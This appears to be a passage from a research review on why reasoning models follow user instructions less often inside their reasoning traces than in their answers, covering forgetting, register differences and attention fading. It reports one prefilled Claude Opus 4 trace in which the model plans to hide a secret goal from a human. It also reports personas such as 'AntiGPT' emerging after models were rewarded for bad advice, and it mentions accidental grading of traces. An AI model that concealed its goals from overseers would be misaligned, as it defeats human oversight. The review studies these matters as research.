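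MathIF also allows an indirect comparison of three related models with 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had only supervised reasoning training, scored 17.1%. DeepScaleR, which other developers made from it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, scored 14.5%. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained DeepScaleR to obey requests about length, and both versions of the resulting model, L1, scored 19.8%. We would expect this pattern if obedience decays without practice and returns with practice, even practice on a single type of instruction. But the drop was only 11 items and the gain only 22, and L1 may have scored higher simply because it writes less.

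### MathIF's results by reasoning length

Reasoning training often makes traces longer. When Fu and colleagues sorted the outputs of three models into six groups by trace length, instruction following declined as the traces got longer. Harder problems also tend to produce longer traces, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Qwen3-32B, for example, followed all its instructions on 73.3% of the grade-school problems but only 18.3% of the AIME problems.

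A second test varied length more directly. Whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its trace, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. As the number of extensions rose from two to eight, the model followed a steadily smaller share of instructions on the grade-school problems. The model's parameters did not change, so forgetting cannot be the cause.

Fu and colleagues also gave this model more reinforcement learning on mathematics, with different limits on response length. Responses over the limit earned no reward. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the MathIF score rose from 17.1% to 19.0%. It fell to 16.4% with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 16.9% with 4,000 and 14.3% with 8,000. All four runs used the same problems for the same number of passes, so a lack of rehearsal can't by itself explain their different scores. The differences are only slightly larger than sampling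 noise, but they suggest that some of what looks like forgetting is an effect of response length.

Finally, the researchers repeated the instructions at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Since the reminder helped, the model cannot have completely lost the ability to obey, and at least part of the shortfall must have another cause.

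### Reinforcement learning often forgets less

The strongest objection to the forgetting explanation is that reinforcement learning seems to cause comparatively little forgetting when a model learns something new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no penalty for departing from the starting model. Performance on six older benchmarks, including IFEval, stayed almost constant under reinforcement learning and fell substantially under supervised fine-tuning. The difference was largest for mathematics.

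This is close to the situation that the forgetting explanation describes, since outcome-only training on mathematics is followed by a test of instruction following. However, the main result is an average over the six benchmarks, so a 12-point loss on IFEval alone would lower it by only 2 points.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained the models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop in performance on their other tests, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and safety. They also measured how often a judge preferred the models' conversational replies to GPT-4's.

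| Model and training | Gain on Countdown (points) | Average loss on other tests (points) | Conversation win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 25.5 | 36.4 | 41.6% → 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 60.4 | −0.5 | 41.6% → 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, supervised | 10.4 | 29.2 | 36.5% → 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement | 29.2 | −0.3 | 36.5% → 34.6% |

A negative loss is a slight improvement. Reinforcement learning taught the models far more about Countdown and cost them almost nothing elsewhere.

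Two other papers report similar results. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models trained on their own samples of code showed no catastrophic forgetting on three other benchmarks, including IFEval. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares how reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning affect the internal circuits of a small Qwen model. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits, but the model learned its new task more slowly.

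### Why small movements might protect old skills

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from responses that it already produces with some probability. Suppose it answers a question correctly with probability $p$. Of all the distributions that always give a correct answer, the closest to the model's own is the one that discards the wrong responses and keeps the right ones in their existing proportions. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution $\pi_0$ is

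$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\log p.$$

This is 0.69 if the model is right half the time, and 4.6 if it is right once in a hundred attempts. Supervised fine-tuning can require a much bigger change, because the model has to reproduce someone else's wording as well as the right answer. If the teacher's choices differ from the model's by an average of 0.1 per token, the total difference over a 1,000-token trace is 100.

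The researchers tested this idea on a small image classifier. They first trained it on two tasks together, telling even digits from odd ones and recognising items of clothing, and then trained it further on the digit task alone. Its divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. In the language models, the figure was 71%. When they trained the classifier on supervised labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. Keeping the divergence small therefore seems to matter more than using reinforcement learning.

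Chen and colleagues also attribute the protection to training on the model's own samples, but they found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. Removing the penalty for departing from the starting model made little difference in most of their experiments, so the penalty probably does not explain the protection either.

Supervised fine-tuning can also damage old skills by teaching a style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a simple mathematical model of classification. Even when every training example is correct, training the model to favor whichever of several equally correct outputs the examples use can shift its decisions on earlier tasks. Exact reinforcement learning from a symmetric start avoids this. The mathematics does not establish the result for language models, but if it carries over, copying another reasoning model's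 traces would be riskier for old skills than learning from outcomes.

### How far the objection reaches

Later studies suggest that reinforcement learning has no general immunity to forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical questions to navigation. Standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting, and a penalty for departing from the previous model did not prevent it. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss of average reward on the old task is at most

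$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ here is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\bar{D}_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. The usual penalty does not directly limit this divergence, because it compares the two models only on the new task.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, question whether training on a model's own samples protects it. They trained small models to imitate larger ones, varying only whether the small or the large model wrote the training text. At a low learning rate, which makes each update small, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. The source of the text mattered much less. The experiment used imitation, not reinforcement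 learning, so it does not overturn the earlier comparisons, but it suggests that their results depend on the size of the updates as well as on who wrote the samples.

Another reason for caution is that results from short training runs may not apply to much longer ones. The Countdown experiment by Chen and colleagues used 10,000 problems, with five responses each and two passes, or about 100,000 responses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for more than 8,000 steps with 512 responses per step, or over 4 million responses. During that training its traces became much longer and showed new habits, so the model was no longer close to its starting point. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the target was far from where the model started.

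These studies show that reinforcement learning need not damage instruction following in general, which makes forgetting a less likely cause of a large fall in compliance. But none of them measured compliance in the trace, so they don't rule out damage there, where long outcome-only training changes the model's writing the most.

### Why forgetting would spare answers

If reinforcement learning erodes obedience mainly in the trace, the most natural explanation is that developers rehearse obedience in the answer. Some reinforcement learning explicitly rewards it. Chen and colleagues trained models on 13,000 prompts with checkable instructions from Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Obedience on new prompts rose by 18.4 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 17.0 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Such rewards could easily offset any erosion from mathematics training.

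The training of DeepSeek-R1 had a similar asymmetry. In the final stage, DeepSeek-AI judged the helpfulness of responses to general requests from the final answer alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but judged harmlessness from the whole response, including the trace. A model trained this way gets regular practice at giving users the answer they asked for, but not the trace they asked for. Two examples aren't enough to show how common this practice is.

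MathIF offers some indirect support. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, followed all its instructions in 15.5% of responses. Qwen3-32B, which went through a fuller set of training stages, did so in 43.8%. This suggests that outcome-only training on reasoning problems does not produce high answer compliance. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewards for obedience.

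This reply requires that obeying instructions in the answer and obeying them in the trace be at least partly separate skills. If they were a single skill, practising one would preserve the other, so rewards for answers would protect traces too and forgetting could not explain the gap. The length of traces might account for some of the separation, because the bound from Luo and colleagues allows a larger loss in a longer response for the same change per token. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a divergence of 0.00001 per token, the maximum loss is 7 percentage points for a response of 1,000 tokens and 22 for one of 10,000, though the actual loss could be smaller.

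### Whether models ever learned to obey in the trace

Forgetting can explain low trace compliance only to the extent that models obeyed trace instructions before reinforcement learning began. If trace compliance was 20% after supervised fine-tuning and 15% after reinforcement learning, forgetting would explain only 5 points of a 40-point gap between trace and answer compliance.

There are reasons to doubt that they obeyed well. Developers often take supervised traces from another reasoning model and keep those that lead to correct answers. Fu and colleagues did this with QwQ-32B, also discarding very long traces, and Shenfeld and colleagues did it with DeepSeek-R1. Neither filter checks whether a trace obeyed an instruction, and the mathematics problems seldom contain one. Even if a developer added instructions about the trace to the prompts, the model that supplied the traces would probably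 ignore most of them, since none of the six models Kwon and colleagues tested complied more than about a quarter of the time. Imitating such traces would teach a new model to ignore the instructions too.

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces could also have caused the forgetting. A model that has learned to follow instructions about a visible explanation might lose some of that skill when it learns to copy long traces that follow no such instructions. This would fit both the large losses in the three released models and the finding that reinforcement learning added almost nothing to the losses in Fu and colleagues' own experiment. Low trace compliance would still result from forgetting, but outcome-only reinforcement learning would not be the main cause. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring trace compliance after each training stage, which is possible for models such as Olmo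 3, whose developers have released the intermediate versions.

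## Third explanation: reasoning text is a different kind of writing from the assistant's replies

In the third explanation, models learned to follow instructions as a habit of the assistant's replies, which presumably made up most of the obedient text in their training. Reasoning text is a different kind of writing, in which a model treats an instruction as something to think about rather than an order about how to write. If a user asks for reasoning in capitals, the model might note in lowercase that the user wants capitals, and then continue in lowercase. This explanation could hold even if models never followed instructions about their reasoning text well.

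Under this explanation, a gap between how well the model follows instructions about its reasoning text and how well it follows instructions about its answers could appear during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would later weaken compliance in the reasoning text only if it made that text less like the assistant's replies.

### How a model tells a trace from a reply

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A fixed format, the chat template, marks off the user's message, the reasoning trace and the answer. GPT-OSS writes a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then a marker that opens a "final" channel, and then the answer (Ronacher, 2026, *What Is Reasoning*). Software outside the model uses these markers to separate the reasoning from the answer. With DeepSeek's models, the software can itself write an opening marker to turn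 thinking on or a closing marker to turn it off.

The markers are special tokens, but the text between them is ordinary text from the same network. Ronacher calls the place where reasoning goes "a learned convention", and models sometimes break it. With thinking turned off, some older models put their reasoning into commands for a software tool.

The probability of each new token depends on the marker $m$ as well as on the prompt $x$ and the text so far:

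$$\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, m, y_{<t}).$$

If the replies in the training data usually follow formatting requests and the traces usually don't, a model will predict the data better when its obedience depends on $m$. It can learn this dependence even if nothing in the training discourages obedience in the trace.

Besides the marker, the model has other clues to what kind of text it is writing. *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment on how models represent the parts of a conversation. The experiment trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which role tag surrounded each token, such as the tag for a user's message or a trace. The training data was hundreds of snippets of web text, each wrapped in different role tags. Since the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could only learn the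 effect of the tags themselves. The post concludes that models infer roles largely from the style of the text, even when the tags indicate something else.

A simple calculation shows how style could outweigh a marker. Suppose a model weighed the evidence like a statistician. Its log-odds that the current text is a trace would be

$$\log\frac{P(\text{trace})}{P(\text{reply})} = a_m + \sum_{j \le t} \log\frac{p(y_j \mid \text{trace}, y_{<j})}{p(y_j \mid \text{reply}, y_{<j})},$$

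where $a_m$ is the evidence from the marker. Let the marker favour "reply" by 5, or about 150 to 1, and let each token of note-like prose favour "trace" by 0.02. The two cancel after 250 tokens, and after that the style wins. Real models needn't combine evidence this way. But if they do something similar, a trace that begins as notes will tend to continue as notes, because everything the model has already written counts as evidence for that register.

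### A weak version and a strong version

In the weak version of this explanation, the same assistant writes both texts but has different habits in each. Traces are full of abandoned attempts and self-corrections, while replies set out finished steps for a reader. An instruction about the trace fails when it clashes with note-taking habits. This fits the ReasonIF results on JSON, which is a common format for replies but a very odd one for rough working. When asked to use JSON, GPT-OSS-120B usually did so in its answers, but no model did so in its trace.

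A model can carry reasoning habits from its training into tasks that don't call for them. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, compared the traces of 12 open models. One of them, Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, had learned to reason only on programming data. It wrote a Python function in its trace for 20% of the competition mathematics problems it was given. Qwen3-8B reasoned about code on only 2% of the same problems, all of which already contained code in their text.

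According to the strong version of this explanation, the model doesn't write the trace as the assistant at all. This version draws on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. The paper leaves open whether anything outside this character also drives the model's behaviour. In the strong version, the trace comes from outside the character, like an author's notes on what a character should say next. A user who writes "you must reason in French" is then addressing the Assistant, and the trace can stay in English.

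The strong version, in its pure form, cannot be true of every model. If no trace instruction reached the writer of the trace, all such instructions should fail about equally often. But DeepSeek-R1 obeyed every ReasonIF request about language, and GPT-6 Astra obeyed most CoTControl instructions in traces of around 1,000 tokens. The strong version also fits poorly with results from the twelve models that Van Deventer and colleagues tested. Models that scored better on addition and style instructions tended to score worse on suppression. If models differed mainly in how far the Assistant writes the trace, all these scores should rise and fall together.

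Low compliance is not in itself a sign that a second author writes the reasoning text. A person who writes a letter in capitals on request does not think in capitals, and few people would let someone else set the format of their rough notes. If the Assistant is modelled on people, as the persona selection model suggests, the same character could write both the replies and the reasoning and still ignore instructions about the reasoning.

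### The sentence-insertion test

Chen, Mao and colleagues came across the problem of trace compliance by accident. They wanted to change how models reasoned by giving them instructions, so they first checked whether the models could follow a very easy one. They gave each model the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and asked it to begin its thinking with the sentence "I am a large language model." A response passed if the sentence appeared within the first 100 words of the trace.

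Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small, a model from the French company Mistral, passed more than half the time, and both did so narrowly. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put the sentence at the start of the answer instead. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus produced it in about 90% of cases, but usually at the end of the trace. Qwen3-1.7B almost never produced it anywhere.

The misplaced sentences are the most interesting result for the register explanation. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B evidently recognized the request and could carry it out, since they wrote the right sentence, but they put it at the start of the reply, where models normally do what users ask. If they had lost the skill or neglected the instruction, they would more likely have left the sentence out altogether.

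The models may have misunderstood what "thinking" referred to. Kwon and colleagues found some evidence against this in ReasonIF, where naming the markers around the trace made no significant difference, but they tested this on only three models and with different instructions.

A model might leave "I am a large language model" out of its trace because the sentence sounds like something an assistant would tell a user. Chen, Mao and colleagues therefore tried sentences that suit a trace better, including one in which the model promises to verify its understanding of the question before solving it. The same failures persisted, so they do not seem to happen because the requested words sound wrong in a trace. If the difference in register between traces and replies is the cause, it must affect whether the model acts on the request at all.

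The difference between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B is also hard to explain with a simple account of training. Both learned from the larger Qwen3-32B, yet one usually put the sentence in the trace and the other in the answer. Subject matter also affected the results, with Magistral-Small doing better on programming questions than on mathematics and Qwen3-8B doing the reverse. A fixed difference in register between reasoning text and replies would not by itself produce these patterns.

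Even the best scores may overstate obedience, because a trace passes if the requested sentence appears anywhere in its first 100 words. A trace that opened with "The user wants me to begin with 'I am a large language model.'" would pass just by quoting the request. A stricter test would require the trace to start with the sentence.

### Discussing an instruction instead of obeying it

If models treat instructions as material to think about in a trace, they should often discuss them there without obeying them. Nishimura-Gasparian measured how often models discuss their instructions in their traces. Models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and Moonshot AI's Kimi family did this very often on both ReasonIF and CoTControl, while the other models did it much less often.

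Some transcripts match the register explanation almost exactly. When the user asked GPT-OSS-120B to reason in French about a simple math problem, the model wrote that it should use French but didn't. In another case, the user asked it to put the word "meow" between its words, and it wrote about doing so but never started.

The overall pattern is less clear. The models that seemed best at following trace instructions were GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, none of which belongs to the families that discuss instructions most. We would expect this if models discuss instructions instead of following them. But GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models still broke most of their instructions while discussing them comparatively rarely, so a model can fail to follow an instruction without discussing it. This is a particular problem for the strong version, because an author planning the Assistant's reply ought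 to mention the user's wishes often.

Discussing the instruction can also cause a failure directly. A model that names a forbidden word to remind itself not to use it has already used it, and DeepSeek-R1 broke its five-word limit in the sentence that restated the limit. Some of the link between discussion and disobedience therefore comes from how traces are scored. Researchers could remove this part by marking the passages that discuss the instruction and scoring only the rest of the trace.

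When Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned models on obedient traces, the models generally discussed the instructions less as they complied more. But he had made those traces by editing the models' ordinary responses to fit each instruction, so the traces contained no such discussion. Because the models learned both behaviors from the same examples, the experiment can't show whether one change caused the other.

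Outcome-only training could teach models to treat instructions as material to reason about. On a test of predicting the output of short Python programs, Chen, Mao and colleagues noticed that Phi-4-reasoning-plus kept checking its answer against the required format. In one trace, the model recalled three times that the answer must contain no extra words, and drafted the formatted answer three times. The researchers point out that an automatic checker can only reward an answer it can find, so planning the format makes a reward more likely.

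A model trained this way regularly practices reading a formatting request in the prompt, thinking about it in the trace and carrying it out in the answer. If it applied the same routine to a request about the trace, it would think about the request there and carry it out in the answer, as Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B did with the requested sentence. This is speculative, but it would connect the register explanation to the first one, since the reward would shape how models handle instructions even though it never scores the trace.

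### Hidden reasoning and reasoning written in the answer

The most direct test for a difference in register is to have a model reason under the same instruction in both its reasoning text and its answer. The ReasonIF comparison comes close to this, and all six models obeyed far more often when they wrote their reasoning inside the answer.

For other models, the question is still in dispute. Some observers think that recent Anthropic models barely distinguish reasoning text from replies, because the two read much alike, and that OpenAI's traces read more like a detached planner's notes about what the assistant should say. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to be a counterexample, since its compliance was very low in traces and much higher in its output. But the higher score is for outputs in general, and settling the question requires the model's score when it works through the problem in its answer.

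If that score were about as high as the one for outputs in general, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would distinguish sharply between its traces and its answers, however similar the text in them sounds. Similarity of tone would then be a poor guide to obedience, which would count against the weak version. If the score were about as low as the one for traces, the model would be failing to follow instructions about its reasoning wherever the reasoning appears. The cause would then have more to do with reasoning itself than with the text being hidden. This would be surprising, because reasoning in an answer is part of a reply the user asked for.

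The comparison can be misleading if the model has already solved the problem in its trace, because writing up a solution leaves more attention for format than finding one does. A better test would turn thinking off for the second condition, so that the model has to solve the problem in its answer. Researchers would also need to compare texts of similar length, or the result could reflect the fourth explanation.

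Chen, Mao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this kind. They had failed to steer the traces by instruction, so they turned thinking off and had Qwen3 models revise their reasoning as ordinary output. Each model summarised its earlier trace as a list of steps, added or removed steps as instructed, and expanded the list into a full trace. The researchers then put the new text back as the model's thinking and let the model answer. Accuracy on GPQA improved for the models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

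These small models could therefore reshape reasoning text usefully when it counted as output. However, they had an existing trace to work from, and the researchers measured accuracy, not how faithfully the models made the edits. The 1.7-billion-parameter version got worse, mostly because summarising its traces already lowered accuracy.

Comparisons between developers won't isolate the effect of outcome-only training on register. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that in some training runs for its recent models, the language models that helped set the rewards could read the traces. According to the review, Anthropic has accidentally graded traces too. A grader that gives higher scores to clear and polite text might push traces towards the style of replies, even if nobody intended it. If one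 company's traces sound more like its assistant's replies than another company's do, differences in accidental grading could be part of the reason.

### Signs of the assistant in traces

A few studies examine traces for signs of the persona the model is writing as. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that o3-mini's traces often refer to its role as ChatGPT. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward some models for incorrect advice and others for correct advice, and had another copy of o3-mini count the traces that mentioned a different persona. Models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned one, such as "AntiGPT" or an "edgy persona", on substantially more prompts.

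This is a usable measure of persona that doesn't involve compliance. It also counts somewhat against the idea that reinforcement learning always separates the trace from the assistant, because the change depended on what the training rewarded. But a mention of ChatGPT is ambiguous, since a model might write "as ChatGPT, I should decline" either because it is speaking as ChatGPT or because it is planning ChatGPT's reply.

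*Echoing* (2025) studies conversations between AI agents, in which an agent that is supposed to act for a customer, say, may slip into the other party's role. It found that the agents rarely checked in their reasoning traces whether a response suited their assigned role, and that the reasoning often seemed to justify decisions the model had already made. This fits the idea that a persona influences the trace less than the reply. However, the lack of such checks is weak evidence, since people rarely remind themselves who they are either. The roles were also temporary ones set for the task, which may influence a model much less than the Assistant persona does.

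An example from Marks and colleagues points the other way. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its trace themselves, with a remark about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI, and planned in the first person how to keep the human from finding out. The trace was evidently in the voice of a character who would also give the reply. But the researchers had written the opening in that voice, so the example shows that a trace can be like this, but not that traces usually are.

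### Measuring register without measuring compliance

The register explanation can easily become circular. If the only sign that traces belong to a different register is that models disobey instructions in them, then "register" is another name for the gap in compliance between traces and replies. The explanation works only if the difference in register also shows up in some other measurement, and that measurement predicts compliance.

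Style is the easiest thing to measure. Chen, Mao and colleagues had a language model compare traces from two reasoning models and list the features that distinguished them, such as redundant checking or switching between hypotheses. The language model then labelled these features in other traces, and a statistical classifier used the labels to predict which model wrote each one. Whenever the classifier was wrong, the language model looked for more features.

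One of their comparisons was between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which other researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The classifier told the two models' traces apart 65% of the time on a set of mathematics problems and 95% of the time on a programming test, compared with 50% for guessing. Reinforcement learning had therefore changed the style of the traces, even in a model that had already learned to reason by imitation. The comparison does not show whether the traces had moved further from the style of replies.

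The same method could compare a model's traces with its own answers. Accuracy would be a poor score for this, because abandoned attempts alone would probably give most traces away, so researchers would need a graded measure of distance. Let $d_i$ be that distance for model $i$, measured on prompts *without* any trace instruction so that obedience cannot affect it. Let $G_i$ be the gap in compliance and $L_i$ the average length of a trace. The register explanation then predicts that $\beta$ is positive in

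$$G_i = \alpha + \beta d_i + \gamma \log L_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the term in $L_i$ allows for the effect of length and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains. A dozen models would give only a crude test. The correlation between distance and gap, after allowing for length, would have to exceed about 0.6 to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Successive versions of one model would make a better comparison, because they share most of their training. If reinforcement learning lowers compliance by changing the register, $d$ should grow as trace compliance falls.

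Researchers could test this explanation inside the model with probes. The probes in *A mechanistic explanation of prompt injection* score how strongly the model represents each token as part of a trace or a reply. If the explanation is right, then among traces of similar length from one model, those with more reply-like scores should comply with instructions more often. This correlation would not show that the representation affects compliance, because a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To check that, researchers could use steering, which here means adding the "reply" direction to the model's activations while it writes a trace, and see whether compliance rises.

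Testing the strong version requires a measure of character as well as role and style. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions in the activations of several models that correspond to a wide range of characters, including the default, the helpful Assistant. Projecting the activations from trace and answer tokens onto these directions would show whether the Assistant character weakens when the trace begins and returns when it ends. If it stayed equally strong throughout, the strong version would be hard to defend, though the weak version could still be true. If steering a trace towards the reply register changed its style but not its compliance with instructions, even the weak version's main claim would fail.

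## Fourth explanation: long reasoning draws the model away from the instruction

Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning traces longer, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. As a trace grows, the instruction makes up a smaller share of the text the model is working from and is further from the words being generated. The model's own writing becomes the main pattern for it to continue.

Longer traces alone could lower compliance during training. Suppose a model complies in 60% of its short traces and 20% of its long ones, and training changes neither rate. If the proportion of long traces rises from 20% to 80%, overall compliance falls from 52% to 28%.

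### How an instruction loses its share of attention

Language models draw on earlier text through attention. For each new token, an attention head gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score $s$ gets a weight proportional to $e^s$. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens with a score of 3, and each of the $n$ trace tokens written so far has a score of 0. Ignoring the rest of the prompt, the instruction's share of attention is

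$$A(n) = \frac{20e^3}{20e^3 + n}.$$

Since $e^3$ is about 20, the instruction has the same weight as about 400 ordinary tokens. It gets about 45% of the attention after 500 trace tokens, but about 5% after 8,000.

A trained model does not necessarily lose attention to the instruction this way. If the instruction's attention score rose from 3 to about 5.8 over the same stretch, its share of attention would stay at 45%. A model could also raise the score only when the instruction matters. Whether real models do either has to be measured.

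### Measurements of fading

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades inside small models. He gave a model two different prompts, followed both with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states after $t$ tokens. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a text 16 times as long leaves about a fifth of the difference. This decay is slower than in the attention example, where the share falls by a factor of nine. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and no instruction training, and the texts were no longer than about 2,000 tokens, so the rate may differ in a large reasoning model.

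Xiang also tested whether extra attention to the instruction helps. He told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, had it write 2,048 tokens, and raised its attention to the instruction. The share of responses entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. In a model three times as large, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. However, a boost that grew with the length of the text worked no better than a constant one of the same average strength. More attention evidently improves obedience, but these results don't show that a gradual loss of attention caused the original failures. The boost also made the larger model much more likely to write about the instruction in the second half of its output, which could break a rule if it happened in a reasoning trace.

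Attention may also weaken with distance. In *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) inserted neutral filler between key conclusions in a trace and the final answer. Increasing the distance by 40% lowered the raw attention score for those conclusions by 19.2% in the last layer of Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in Gemma-4-31B. They used raw scores because attention weights shrink automatically as a text grows. But adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a 19.2% drop in the raw score can't be read as a 19.2% loss of influence. The study also measured attention to the model's own conclusions, not to a user's instructions.

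Li and colleagues measured attention to instructions during both the reasoning and the answer. In most cases, the model gave less attention to the words that stated a constraint while writing its answer if it had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made compliance worse. Part of the drop is automatic, because the total attention weight is fixed and the reasoning text takes a share of it.

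Li and colleagues found little sign that longer reasoning does more harm, as it should if the amount of intervening text were the main problem. Across 13 models, the correlation between the length of the reasoning and the change in compliance on IFEval ranged from −0.18 to 0.15. The two most negative values came from the two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so length may matter more for reasoning models. But on a second benchmark with more complex instructions, the correlations for these two were close to zero.

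Studies of long conversations give this explanation some support, but conversations are only loosely comparable to reasoning traces. *Rhea* (2025) reports that standard models follow specific constraints less and less as a conversation goes on. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) examines one attention head in LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations. The head's attention to the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for a conversation, dropped sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within them. A reasoning trace is part of a single turn, so a drop between turns may be weak evidence about traces. However, all the turns of a conversation had to fit within 4,096 tokens, and a single trace can be much longer.

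### The model's own text as a pattern

A model's earlier writing can help it follow an instruction as well as draw it away from one. Xiang let small models continue freely from each prompt in a pair, then tried to identify the prompt from the text alone. After 512 tokens, Xiang could no longer detect differences in detail, phrasing or genre, but could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time. Xiang argues that the text itself preserves the language, because a model that has started in French predicts each new word from earlier French text.

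This could help explain why models in ReasonIF followed the language instruction best. Once a trace starts in the requested language, the model can continue in it with little further attention to the request. The earlier text helps less with a ban on a particular word, because the word's absence does not show that it is forbidden.

A model can start out following an instruction and still drift from it. Nishimura-Gasparian shows a transcript in which GPT-OSS-20B had to alternate capital and small letters. Both the original model and a version fine-tuned to follow trace instructions began correctly but eventually returned to ordinary writing. By then each had a stretch of alternating text to continue, so the habit of normal capitalization must have been stronger than the recent pattern.

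Early text can also affect much later parts of a trace. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that replacing a trace's first token with one typical of longer reasoning lengthened the rest of the trace, even when the other opening tokens stayed the same. The effect was concentrated at a few later positions, where the model also attended more to the first token. An instruction that receives little attention on average could likewise have a strong effect at the few points where it matters.

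### Longer traces have more chances to fail

For many instructions, a longer text is less likely to comply throughout, even if the instruction's influence stays constant. Suppose each sentence of a trace obeys the instruction with probability 0.99, independently of the others. A trace of 100 sentences then complies throughout 37% of the time, and a trace of 300 sentences 5% of the time. An answer of ten sentences would comply 90% of the time, so length alone can produce a large gap in compliance between traces and answers.

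To detect real decay, researchers need the chance of a *first* violation at each position, given that there has been none before:

$$h_t = P(\text{first violation at sentence } t \mid \text{no violation in sentences } 1,\dots,t-1).$$

Statisticians call this the hazard. The probability that a trace of $n$ sentences complies is

$$T(n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t).$$

To estimate the hazard $h_t$, researchers would take all the traces that reach sentence $t$ without a violation and calculate the share that break the rule there. If the hazard is flat, longer traces break the rule more often only because they have more chances to do so, but if it rises with $t$, obedience is decaying as the trace gets longer.

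The table compares a constant hazard of 1% with one that starts at 0.02% and rises by 0.02 percentage points with every sentence.

| Hazard | Compliance after 10 sentences | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| Rising | 99% | 36% | 0.01% |

Someone who scored only whole traces of 100 sentences could not tell the two models apart.

Hazards can also mislead when the traces differ in difficulty. Suppose half the traces have a constant hazard of 10% per sentence and half a constant hazard of 0.2%. The average hazard starts at 5.1%. After 30 sentences, nearly all the traces with the higher hazard have failed, and the average among the rest is 0.6%, although no trace has become more reliable. A rising hazard is good evidence of decay, but because mixing easy and hard cases hides decay, a flat or falling hazard does not rule it out unless the researchers have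 compared similar prompts and instructions.

Some instructions, such as ending the trace with a set phrase, give the model only one chance to fail, however long the trace is. If compliance with such an instruction fell as traces got longer, at a fixed level of difficulty, repeated chances to fail could not be the reason.

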